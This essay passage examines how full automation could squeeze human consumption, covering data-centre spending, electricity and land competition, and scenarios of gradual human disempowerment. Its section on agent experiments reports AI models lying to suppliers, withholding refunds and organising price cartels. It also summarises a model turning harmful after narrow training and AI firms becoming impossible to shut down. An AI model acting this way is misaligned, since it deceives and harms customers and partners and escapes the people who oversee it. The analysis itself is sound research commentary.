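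The change in the labour share is smaller worldwide. An ILO official quoted in UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) said that labour income had grown by 53%, five percentage points less than productivity over the same period. That implies the labour share fell by about 3%, or less than two percentage points.

### What AI investment has displaced so far

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the other large builders of data centres will spend around $800 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, according to a Capital Economics estimate in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). That is a huge sum for a handful of companies, but American households spend as much in 13 days. The growth in household spending over the past year, nearly $1.3 trillion before inflation, was larger than the companies' entire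 budget. (Some of that budget also goes on things other than AI, and some of it on sites abroad.)

Data centres could require investment of 3.6% of American GDP every year through 2032, according to an estimate in a paper presented in Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026). If all of this came out of household consumption, consumption would fall from about 68% of GDP to 64%, its share in 1990.

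So far, AI spending seems to have displaced other investment rather than consumption. In the third quarter, consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%, while housing investment shrank by 3.3%, according to the first official estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Housing investment had by then fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Krugman, in *AI Versus Everything Else*, explains this as crowding out. Nearly everybody who wants a job has one, so the economy has few idle resources, and heavy borrowing by AI companies pushes up interest rates for everyone else. Higher rates hurt a builder who needs a 30-year loan for flats more than a company buying chips that will be obsolete in a few years.

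National accounts treat a new house as investment, but people consume it for decades by living in it. If fewer houses are built now, people will consume less later, and this year's consumption share can't reflect that.

Two things have protected consumption in the meantime. Workers and factories abroad make most of the equipment, and the AI boom has made shareholders richer, so they spend more. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the boom. Data centres alone had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but together with the rise in share prices they had raised it by about 0.6%. Furman stresses that this is a single model, and he left out any effect of AI on productivity. Capital Economics expects that if AI investment slows, the greatest harm could come from shareholders cutting their spending. At the moment, investment in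 machines and consumption mostly rise together, at least for people who own shares.

### Bidding for electricity

Electricity is the clearest case of competition between people's consumption and machines', because homes and data centres buy power from the same grids. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres in the United States used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and projected that their share would reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028. American homes used about eight times as much electricity as data centres in 2023.

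The best evidence that data centres raise household bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that the 2025–26 auction would have cost $9.3 billion less, or 63% less, without existing and expected data centres. Homes use somewhat less than 40% of the electricity, so if everybody paid in proportion to their use, households' share of that $9.3 billion would be about $50 per person for the year.

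Part of that cost came from data centres that didn't exist yet, because the auction buys capacity for forecast demand. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State University estimated in 2025 that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average cost of generating electricity by 8% nationally by 2030, and by more than 25% in parts of Virginia.

In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), Ryan Wiser and colleagues found that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more. They estimated that 10% more demand went with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The likely reason is that much of a bill pays for wires and poles, which cost about the same however much power they carry. If a grid costs $100 a year and sells 1,000 units, it must charge $0.10 per unit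 to cover that cost. If a data centre buys another 200 units, the charge falls to $0.083. Wiser and colleagues attributed the price rises mainly to other causes, including replacement of old equipment, storms, wildfires and the price of gas.

The two findings are compatible because a new customer lowers everyone's bill while the grid has spare capacity and raises it once the grid needs new power stations and lines. Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, may have been near that point in 2024. The state legislature's research staff found that data centres were then paying their full share of costs, but that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month, adjusted for inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040.

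A higher price doesn't by itself show that machines are taking electricity away from people. If the price rises by 8% and households use 0.2% less for every 1% increase, they use only about 1.6% less electricity, but their bills go up by about 6%. They mostly give up other things they would have bought with that money. Power station owners receive the money and may spend it on their own consumption or on new power stations that later lower the price. Data centres also use much of their electricity to answer people's questions and show them films, which is human consumption too.

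Machines can also displace people without raising prices. In 2022, the Greater London Authority warned that new housing in three west London boroughs might have to wait until the 2030s for a grid connection, largely because data centres had already reserved the capacity. The network operator had allocated connections in order of application, not to the highest bidder.

### Energy, land and food

People and their machines currently use about 20 terawatts, counting both fuel and electricity. That is a tiny fraction of the power physically available, but they use a larger fraction of the available land.

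| What people use | Out of what total | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts of energy | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts leaving the Sun | 1 in 19 trillion |
| 20 terawatts of energy | 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reaching Earth | 1 in 8,650 |
| 48 million km² of farmland | Land that isn't ice or desert | Nearly half |

Farming needs so much land because crops are poor solar collectors. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, so eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts. But the world's farmland receives about 8,600 terawatts of sunlight, at an average of perhaps 180 watts per square metre. That is 5% of all the sunlight reaching Earth, and more than 400 times the energy people use for everything else.

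Much of this land is used to produce meat and milk. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in 2018 that a world without animal products would need about three-quarters less farmland. Growing edible microbes in solar-powered factories could reduce the land needed further. Dorian Leger and colleagues calculated in 2021 that this could produce about ten times as much protein per hectare as any staple crop.

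Solar farms already compete with crops for land. American cropland rents for about $160 an acre per year, and solar developers often offer about $1,000. Solar farms don't yet need enough land to threaten the food supply. At about 10 watts per square metre, supplying all 20 terawatts of the world's energy use would take 2 million square kilometres, or 4% of the world's farmland.

But these margins look smaller if machines multiply. Suppose energy use grew by 25% a year, the growth rate of the earlier AK economy without human consumption. It would reach 100 times its present level in 21 years, match all the sunlight reaching Earth in 41 years, and match the Sun's entire output in about 137. Heat would become a problem well before year 41. If the hundredfold increase came from nuclear power, or from sunlight collected in space and used on Earth, it would release about 2,000 terawatts and heat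 the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, or very roughly 3°C. Data centres need cooling too, so heat might push machines to expand in space, which would leave more room for people.

### Whether being cheap is enough

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so machines with the whole Sun to use would lose less than a billionth of its light by leaving Earth alone. Some people find this reassuring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, replied in 2024 in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* that such a small loss doesn't mean machines would accept it. He compared Earth's share of sunlight to the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's roughly $170 billion, which is $77. Arnault doesn't give people $77 just because they ask, even though he wouldn't notice the loss.

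Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy the sunlight. He compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault might well enjoy the biscuit, but he can get one much more cheaply elsewhere. After full automation, machines could likewise do anything people offered to do in return for sunlight, and the wages people could get might be too low to live on.

Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. After the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, he and his company pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral. That is around 0.1% of his fortune, a share millions of times larger than the fraction that Earth would need. The pledge is a good objection to the idea that the very rich never give up small sums for nothing. But Arnault cared about the cathedral, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about AI systems that don't care about people at all. Whether AI systems would care at least slightly is a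 separate question, and many of Yudkowsky's critics think they might.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems could care a little about people. His reasoning was that people care a little about many things, including other animals' wishes, and AI systems that learn from people might pick up at least a trillionth of that concern. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, replied that a system might instead care about something that only resembles human welfare, and satisfy that concern without keeping any actual people. Nobody has good evidence about what such a powerful system would care about, so I don't think either side can be very confident.

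How much a slight concern would achieve depends on its form. Suppose an owner controls resources R, gives h of them to people, and puts a small weight w on people's welfare. If both people and the owner's own projects bring diminishing returns, the owner might maximise

(1 − w) ln(R − h) + w ln h,

which gives h = wR. If R is the Sun's output and w is one in a billion, people get 380,000 terawatts, more than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. If w is one in a trillion, they get 380 terawatts. That is 19 times what they use now, but less than 5% of the sunlight that falls on today's farms, so they would have to make food more efficiently. If w is zero, people get nothing, however large R is.

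If the owner instead cares about each extra unit equally, and maximises

(R − h) + wh,

people get nothing for any w below one. Even an owner who valued a unit spent on people at 99% of a unit spent on machines would spend everything on machines. The hopeful answer therefore requires a concern that is strong for the first few resources that people need and weaker after that. Human charity often works like this, since most donors care more about preventing starvation than about making well-fed people richer.

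How much an owner loses by sparing people also depends on when the loss occurs. Earth receives a negligible share of the Sun's output, but it is a large part of what machines can reach at the beginning. In the von Neumann example, feeding the original attendants forever reduced the stock of machines after 30 years by 39%. At 30% growth, the stock makes up that loss in about two years. A perfectly patient owner who expected to use the Sun for another five billion years would hardly notice a two-year delay, but an owner who discounted the future by 4% a year would lose about 8% of the project's value.

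Another answer is that someone who values human lives, and has enough resources to make a worthwhile offer, could pay AI systems to spare people. If people kept control of some AI systems, they could pay the others to leave Earth alone, which seems plausible if power is divided among several owners. Some writers extend this to civilisations elsewhere, or to people in possible worlds where AI stayed under control, who might reward the kind of system that spares people. This version relies on contested theories about how agents should act towards others they can never meet.

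Humans could keep some control over how sunlight is used. A commenter on *On eating the sun*, an essay about taking the Sun apart for its energy, expects that even a vaguely democratic system with some respect for human rights would keep Earth, because most people would want to go on living there. People would then not have to persuade an indifferent owner that leaving them sunlight would be only a small loss.

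Poverty today is a partial test of whether people will pay a small cost to support others. Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues estimated in *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2025) that cash transfers could nearly end extreme poverty for about 0.3% of world output, which is less than half of what the large technology companies are spending this year. Hundreds of millions of people remain extremely poor. Rich countries give about 0.3% of their income in foreign aid, so they put some weight on people elsewhere, but they spend much of that money on other things, including housing refugees at home.

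## Experiments with AI agents that manage money

Current AI systems offer another partial test. Researchers have given them small businesses to run, usually with an instruction to make money, and recorded how the systems treated customers, suppliers and rivals.

### A vending machine and one simulated year

The best-known test is Vending-Bench, from the San Francisco company Andon Labs. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, runs a simulated vending machine. The first version mostly tested competence. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in loops from which it rarely recovered.

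The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the model $500 and one simulated year. The model looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee for the machine's location. Dissatisfied customers write to ask for refunds. The model's instructions are to maximise profit, and it is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end, so the goal gives customers' welfare no weight of its own. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can trade with one another.

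Andon Labs published the newest results on 24 September 2026 in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. Each of the three models ran the business alone six times. They then competed in four arena games, and GPT-6 Sol won three. The table also includes some earlier models. Its balances are averages from solo runs and include the initial $500, while the conduct it describes comes from both solo runs and arena games.

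| Model | Reported | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | September 2026 | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games, paid almost no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | September 2026 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
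| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | $8,018 | Organised a price cartel, withheld refunds |

(Andon Labs gives the number of solo runs behind the earlier models' averages as five on one page and six on another.)

Deception doesn't seem to be necessary for high profits here, since the most profitable model in the table never lied, although the second most profitable did. Honesty doesn't clearly explain the low profits of Claude Opus 4.8 either, which behaved better than its predecessors in May 2026 but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that it reasoned at much greater length, and so had to compress its memory more than twice as often.

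### Refunds that bring nothing back

A real shop that refuses refunds may lose customers, but in one simulated game, Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for refusing them. It reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text that a model processes). On that view, a refund is purely an expense, like food for a former worker in a fully automated economy.

Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, or about $109 a game, and still won. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished with roughly $7,400 in July and Opus 5 with about $7,000, so GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds per game were about 1.5% of the money it finished with. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who asked and made more money in the arena than Claude Opus 4.7, which refunded nobody.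 According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 had listed "refund avoidance" among its successes at the end of the year because it had saved hundreds of dollars.

So models with the same goal treated customers in opposite ways. GPT-5.5 may have learned in training to deal fairly with people, or it may have predicted that refunds would help sales. Either would produce the same refunds in Vending-Bench. After full automation, however, an AI manager with a habit of fairness might go on supplying people whose purchases no longer mattered, while one protecting its sales would stop. Researchers could test which explanation is right by telling the model that refunds cannot affect future sales.

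The customers were simulated, and signs of this may lead a model to respond to complaints as it would in a game. Each run also starts over with $500, so a 1.5% expense can't build up over generations as it would in the selection models.

### Cartels, and who sets the goal

Price fixing hurts more customers than refusing a single refund, because it affects everyone who buys. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Opus 4.6 recruited all its rivals into a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some of those broken truces may have helped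 customers, since prices tend to fall when a cartel breaks up.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported in June 2026 that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, had formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In Vending-Bench, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. Opus 5 later colluded in every game, but two months after that, in September, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

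Opus 5.5 was less scrupulous with suppliers. In one run it paid $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. Some of the simulated suppliers also try to cheat the model.

Much simpler software can collude too. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. One explanation is that the algorithms hadn't tried lower prices enough. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a simulation in which two AI sellers priced competitively when they couldn't communicate and close to the monopoly level when they could. Banning messages between sellers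 might help, but it probably wouldn't always be enough, since the algorithms in Hadfield and Koh's survey kept prices high while acting independently.

The July arena games had only nominal oversight, since models could write to management but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. TechRepublic also describes the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which AI systems manage other AI systems. Explicitly telling the managers not to coerce the other systems reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested. Owners can therefore influence how a machine manager treats others through its instructions as well as their choice of model.

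Andon Labs made the bank balance the goal in Vending-Bench so that models would know exactly what to optimise. The benchmark shows how models pursue that narrow goal, but the owners of an automated economy might instead tell AI managers to keep people well supplied without going bankrupt.

### Shops with real customers

Anthropic's shop experiment, Project Vend, produced almost the opposite problem. In early 2025, the company let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model was again instructed to "generate profits" (Willison, 2025, *Project Vend*), and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

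The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It also offered employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. In a second phase, the shop did better with a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. But as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out, Anthropic introduced these changes together, so their separate effects aren't known. By Anthropic's account, discounts fell by about 80% under the chief executive, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

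The Wall Street Journal tried a similar arrangement in its newsroom in December 2025, with $1,000 to start. Reporters persuaded the AI shopkeeper to give away its stock. It also ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up in debt.

This generosity didn't necessarily reflect concern for people, since companies train language models to help whoever is talking to them, and the customers exploited that. People who never wrote to the shop got nothing. If people in an automated economy depended on persuading machine managers to feed them, they would need access to those managers, and the managers would have to remain easy to persuade. Recent models protect their profits much better, at least in simulations.

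These shops were also tiny and had unusual customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs for physical work such as restocking. Nobody depended on these machines to live, so they provide little evidence about how a manager would treat people who could get food nowhere else.

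### Asking models what they value

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, instead asked language models directly which of two outcomes they preferred. The outcomes included sums of money for the model, lives saved in different countries, and the wellbeing of particular people and AI systems. Larger models answered more consistently, so a utility function could describe their choices.

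The method assumes that each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ. The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To compare different amounts, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N units of something as a·ln N + b, and then worked out how many units of one thing were worth as much as one unit of another.

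By this measure, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would have traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of some other AI systems above that of some people. An AI manager with such preferences might favour machines over people even if nobody had told it to.

But large exchange rates can come from weak preferences. Suppose a model chooses to save one person in country A over one in country B 60% of the time, and σ is 1 for both outcomes. The gap in utility is then 0.36. One life in country A is worth six in country B if a is 0.2 for country B, but only two if a is 0.5. A large exchange rate may therefore partly reflect a low a, which means that extra lives make little difference to the model's answers.

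The answers may also depend on how researchers ask. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers about values varied a lot with the format of the question, and that models responded erratically to instructions to adopt a particular viewpoint. A model that has to pick one of two options can seem to have a firm preference when it only leans slightly, and it might call the options equally good if allowed to. Hadfield and Koh cite this work as one reason to doubt that economists can treat AI agents as ordinary people with stable preferences, although they also cite several studies in which models behaved consistently.

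Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then suggested that someone with marital problems hire an assassin. Training for one narrow purpose can therefore change how a model treats people in unrelated situations. Vending-Bench instructs models to seek profit but doesn't train them to do so. An owner who trained an AI manager to seek profit over millions of transactions might get one that treated people better or worse than any of the models in the table.

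### Simulated economies

Simulations of whole economies can include many agents, but some leave out what people receive. Qian and Liu model an economy in which people and AI agents share a fixed stock of productive capital. In the version where AI agents produce independently, total output is the sum of what people and AI agents produce, and ω is the AI agents' share of the capital.

Qian and Liu set ω at 5% and used Chinese data for many of the other figures. By their formula, a planner who wanted the largest total output would start with ω at about 78% and raise it to about 87% after 20 years. Starting at 78% instead of 5% would raise total output by about half but reduce people's own output by 45%. People could still be better off if they received what the AI agents produced, but the model doesn't cover who receives it.

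In The AI Economist, a project published in 2020 by researchers at the software company Salesforce, simulated people gathered materials, traded and built houses while an AI planner set taxes to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. On this measure, an economy with output of 80 and an equality score of 0.7 beats one with output of 100 and a score of 0.5. The planner's tax system scored about 16% higher than one based on a standard formula from tax theory. As with the Ramsey planner, people's share mattered because the researchers had put it into the objective.

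AI agents may serve people's welfare poorly even when it is part of their objective. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) measured how much simulated customers gained when AI agents shopped for them. The best models came close to the highest possible gain when search worked perfectly, but did much worse in larger markets. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

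## Long-run scenarios and the assumptions behind them

A Vending-Bench run covers one simulated year, but machines might take decades to crowd people out of an economy, if they ever do. Several writers have explored such long periods through scenarios, which are stories about how an automated economy might develop and end up. A scenario can show what would have to be true for its ending to come about, but it isn't evidence that the ending will. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who debate the economics of AI often don't state their key assumptions, or don't notice them at all.

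The main scenarios differ in who owns the machines, what the machines pursue and how strong competition is. Those assumptions largely determine how much people consume, both in total and as a share of output.

### Getting richer and mattering less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the economy without any AI system rebelling. People influence firms and governments partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because firms need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

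Firms would have strong reasons to replace people. A firm whose managers check every decision would lose business to a competitor that moves faster by letting AI systems decide. Employers must also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, while few such rules apply to AI systems. Even if each system did exactly what its operator asked, the economy as a whole could still drift away from what people want.

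In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or public transfers, but AI systems command a growing share of the economy's resources until almost all activity serves them. They might, for example, build huge computing centres for calculations that no human understands. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fall, because people could no longer decide how most of the economy's resources were used.

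The consumption share alone can't show whether this has happened. The Ramsey planner with θ = 1 also gives people a small share of output, which shrinks if machines keep improving, but it does so to give them more later. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring control more directly, for instance by tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make.

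In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or firms stop making what people need because serving machines pays better. Some things, including new drugs and virtual worlds full of AI characters, might stay cheap even when people can't afford enough food.

### How a smaller share becomes a shortage

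Rising rents could turn the milder outcome into the worse one. They also became a problem for the spender in the earlier example. Suppose output starts at 100 and grows by 15% a year, and total land rent is always 5% of output. People own no land and rent 30% of it for homes and farms. They live on public pensions, which total 60 at the start and rise by 5% a year.

| Year | Output | People's income | Their share of output | Rent they pay | Left for everything else |
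|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60.0 | 60% | 1.5 | 58.5 |
| 15 | 814 | 124.7 | 15% | 12.2 | 112.5 |
| 30 | 6,621 | 259.3 | 3.9% | 99.3 | 160.0 |
| 40 | 26,786 | 422.4 | 1.6% | 401.8 | 20.6 |

For 29 years, the amount people have left after paying rent grows every year, and anyone who warned of a shortage would seem to be wrong. Then that amount shrinks, and in year 41 rent exceeds their whole income, even though their income is by then more than seven times its starting level.

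Changing a single assumption can reverse this result.

| What changes | Left after 40 years | When land takes all their income |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6 | Year 41 |
| People own the land they use | 422.4 | Never |
| People own it, but pay half its rent in tax | 221.5 | Year 49 |
| Rents rise by 5% a year instead of 15% | 411.8 | Never |
| Pensions rise by 15% a year instead of 5% | 15,670 | Never |

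Rents might rise more slowly than output if machines expanded mostly in space or had little use for farmland. People would still receive only 1.6% of output in year 40, the same share that leaves them close to ruin in the original example, but they would be better off than in that example because they would pay less for land.

The worry about supply chains is less convincing while people are still getting richer. Iceland has less than 0.005% of the world's population, yet Icelanders can buy nearly everything that people in larger countries can. But they mostly buy things that many people elsewhere also want. Machines don't need bread or antibiotics, so people in a mostly machine economy would have to cover the whole cost of bakeries and drug factories themselves. They could do that only if the land and energy for those facilities were affordable.

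### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives competition a larger role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His story begins with software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Companies that use it negotiate and deliver faster than their rivals. Automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities start to trade with one another and with robotic manufacturers. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Each company aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible.

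The production web serves people very well at first, unlike the loop of steel and mining robots in the Slate Star Codex post. Its companies sell goods at very low prices and give generous retirement packages to the workers they replace. Competition law is little help, because it applies mainly when consumers are worse off, and they aren't. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everybody realises that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

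In a faster version, companies run entirely by software give away solar-powered houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. They then build factories that build other factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. Without that limit, one factory would become 60 million in ten days.

Critch tells the story in several orders, all with the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business and the stricter countries give in. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He concludes that making one company or AI system safe might not be enough, and that somebody would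 also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

But a company that faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade in the same network, and shareholders who wanted to survive would tell it to keep the air breathable. Competition can't explain the ending by itself. The story also relies on companies whose real objectives are opaque, because developers trained their software for productive business practices and nobody fully understands what it learned to pursue. Competition explains why people adopt such software and find it hard to give up.

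Shareholders would be less effective at protecting things that nobody owns. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, each with different shareholders. Each company can gain 1 unit by polluting the air, which does 2 units of damage spread evenly over all the shareholders. A company's own shareholders bear only 0.002 units of the damage it causes, so they tell it to pollute. If every company does so, each group of shareholders gains 1 unit and loses 2. This can happen even when every machine does what its owners want, and stopping it takes a law or an agreement among the owners.

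### Retired owners

The economist Robin Hanson expects property to protect people better than that. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compares living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees need the locals to respect property, but not to want their skills or share their values. He thought that if robots used the same law with people as among themselves, people's "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place to live, though not a central one.

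Hanson later developed a detailed version for brain emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular people's brains. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says that all humans would soon have to retire but would collectively be rich and quickly get richer. Ems would typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. They would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. The summary of his book, *The Age of Em*, describes humans as living comfortably on the margins of em society.

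Ems, the software workers in Hanson's economy, earn barely enough to cover the cost of running them. Their upkeep is therefore an input cost, as workers' upkeep is in von Neumann's economy, while the owners' consumption is still a purpose of production. These owners are the people whom automation put out of work.

Hanson thinks the em economy might double every month or faster. Output that doubled monthly would be 4,096 times as large after a year. If people initially consumed 60% of output and increased their consumption a hundredfold in that year, their share would fall to about 1.5%. Bryan Caplan, another economist, finds such growth wildly implausible because every doubling would run into new bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources. Slower growth would not change the basic picture, since people who own enough capital can live off it at any growth rate.

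Hanson's claim is only about humans collectively, and he advises people to make sure beforehand that they have assets or insurance to live on.

### Whether machines would respect human property

Hanson's retirees depend on machines leaving their property alone even though people have nothing useful to offer. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, makes the strongest published argument that machines would do this out of self-interest. He points out that the other 49 American states could take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, by amending the constitution or winning a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that taking everything would destroy trust in property rights. If AI systems robbed humans, each system would likewise have to worry about being next, and others would stop working and investing.

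In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan summarises the argument that property rights have helped people coordinate throughout history, so very intelligent AI systems would want some system of property too. This argument doesn't require machines to like people, trade with them or fear them.

A small calculation shows how much fear it would take. Suppose people own a fraction h of all property, and machine owners could seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Suppose also that the seizure creates a probability p that any given owner later loses everything. Each owner's expected wealth is then multiplied by

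(1 − p)/(1 − h),

so the seizure pays only if p is smaller than h. When people own 10% of everything, a 10% risk is enough to deter machine owners from robbing them. When people own 0.1%, a risk of 0.1% is enough. A shrinking share of wealth could therefore make people safer from theft, because there is less to steal.

But p might be close to zero if machine owners could agree to rob humans and nobody else. Assadi considers this possibility and two others, in which property rights belong only to a single dominant AI system or only to systems that are extremely good at coordinating. A single dominant system would face no threat from anyone else. Assadi puts the chance of the runaway software improvement that might produce one at 5–10%, based on evidence he calls weak.

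Assadi also doubts that AI systems would coordinate perfectly, because even rational parties hide information and can't always commit to keeping promises. He notes that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but doesn't take his stock. (The ice-cream seller also has police and voters on his side, which people might lack in a machine economy.) If AI systems joined human organisations gradually, Assadi sees no reason why alliances would put all the machines on one side. Sudden contact between very unequal societies is more dangerous, and he gives the colonisation of Tasmania as the clearest case of a total expropriation that may have benefited the colonisers.

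Assadi wants to give AI systems property rights so that they have something to lose from a violent seizure. Korinek's model seems to point the other way, but it concerns a different danger, in which machines with property rights can drive the human population towards zero by outbidding people for land. Secure titles could protect people who own land without helping people who rent it.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under current law, humans and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does. Giving AI systems the right to hold property and make contracts would allow many small trades, which both sides would lose if they fought. But as Assadi points out, their argument assumes that AI systems will want to buy human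 labour, which they wouldn't under full automation.

People could also lose their property legally. If a government taxed land at its market value, a family whose flat could hold several hundred server racks might owe far more than it could pay. Machine owners would pay the same tax, so it wouldn't make them doubt their own titles, and Assadi's argument would give them no reason to oppose it. In the pension example, people who own their land but pay half its rent in tax last only eight years longer than people who rent. Owning shares in the machines would help, since the shares would rise in value with the economy, but people would have to reinvest enough of the income to keep up.

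Kulveit and colleagues give the strongest published account of why governments might allow this to happen. In a later critique of growth models, Kulveit points out that property titles depend on states to enforce them. States funded by AI profits would have the incentives that "The Intelligence Curse" describes. If AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws, people might be unable to understand a change that took away their property, let alone fight it. Public pensions would not solve the problem, because they would not make the state depend on the people who relied on it.

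Even a small risk of expropriation adds up over time. In an exchange with Hanson published by Econlib (2016), Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans. Because ems live fast, he put the chance in a single human year at about 40%, which implies roughly 100 em generations per year. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he adds that the risk would probably rise over time, as ems developed a separate identity and lost their social ties to humans. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, with few guarantees.

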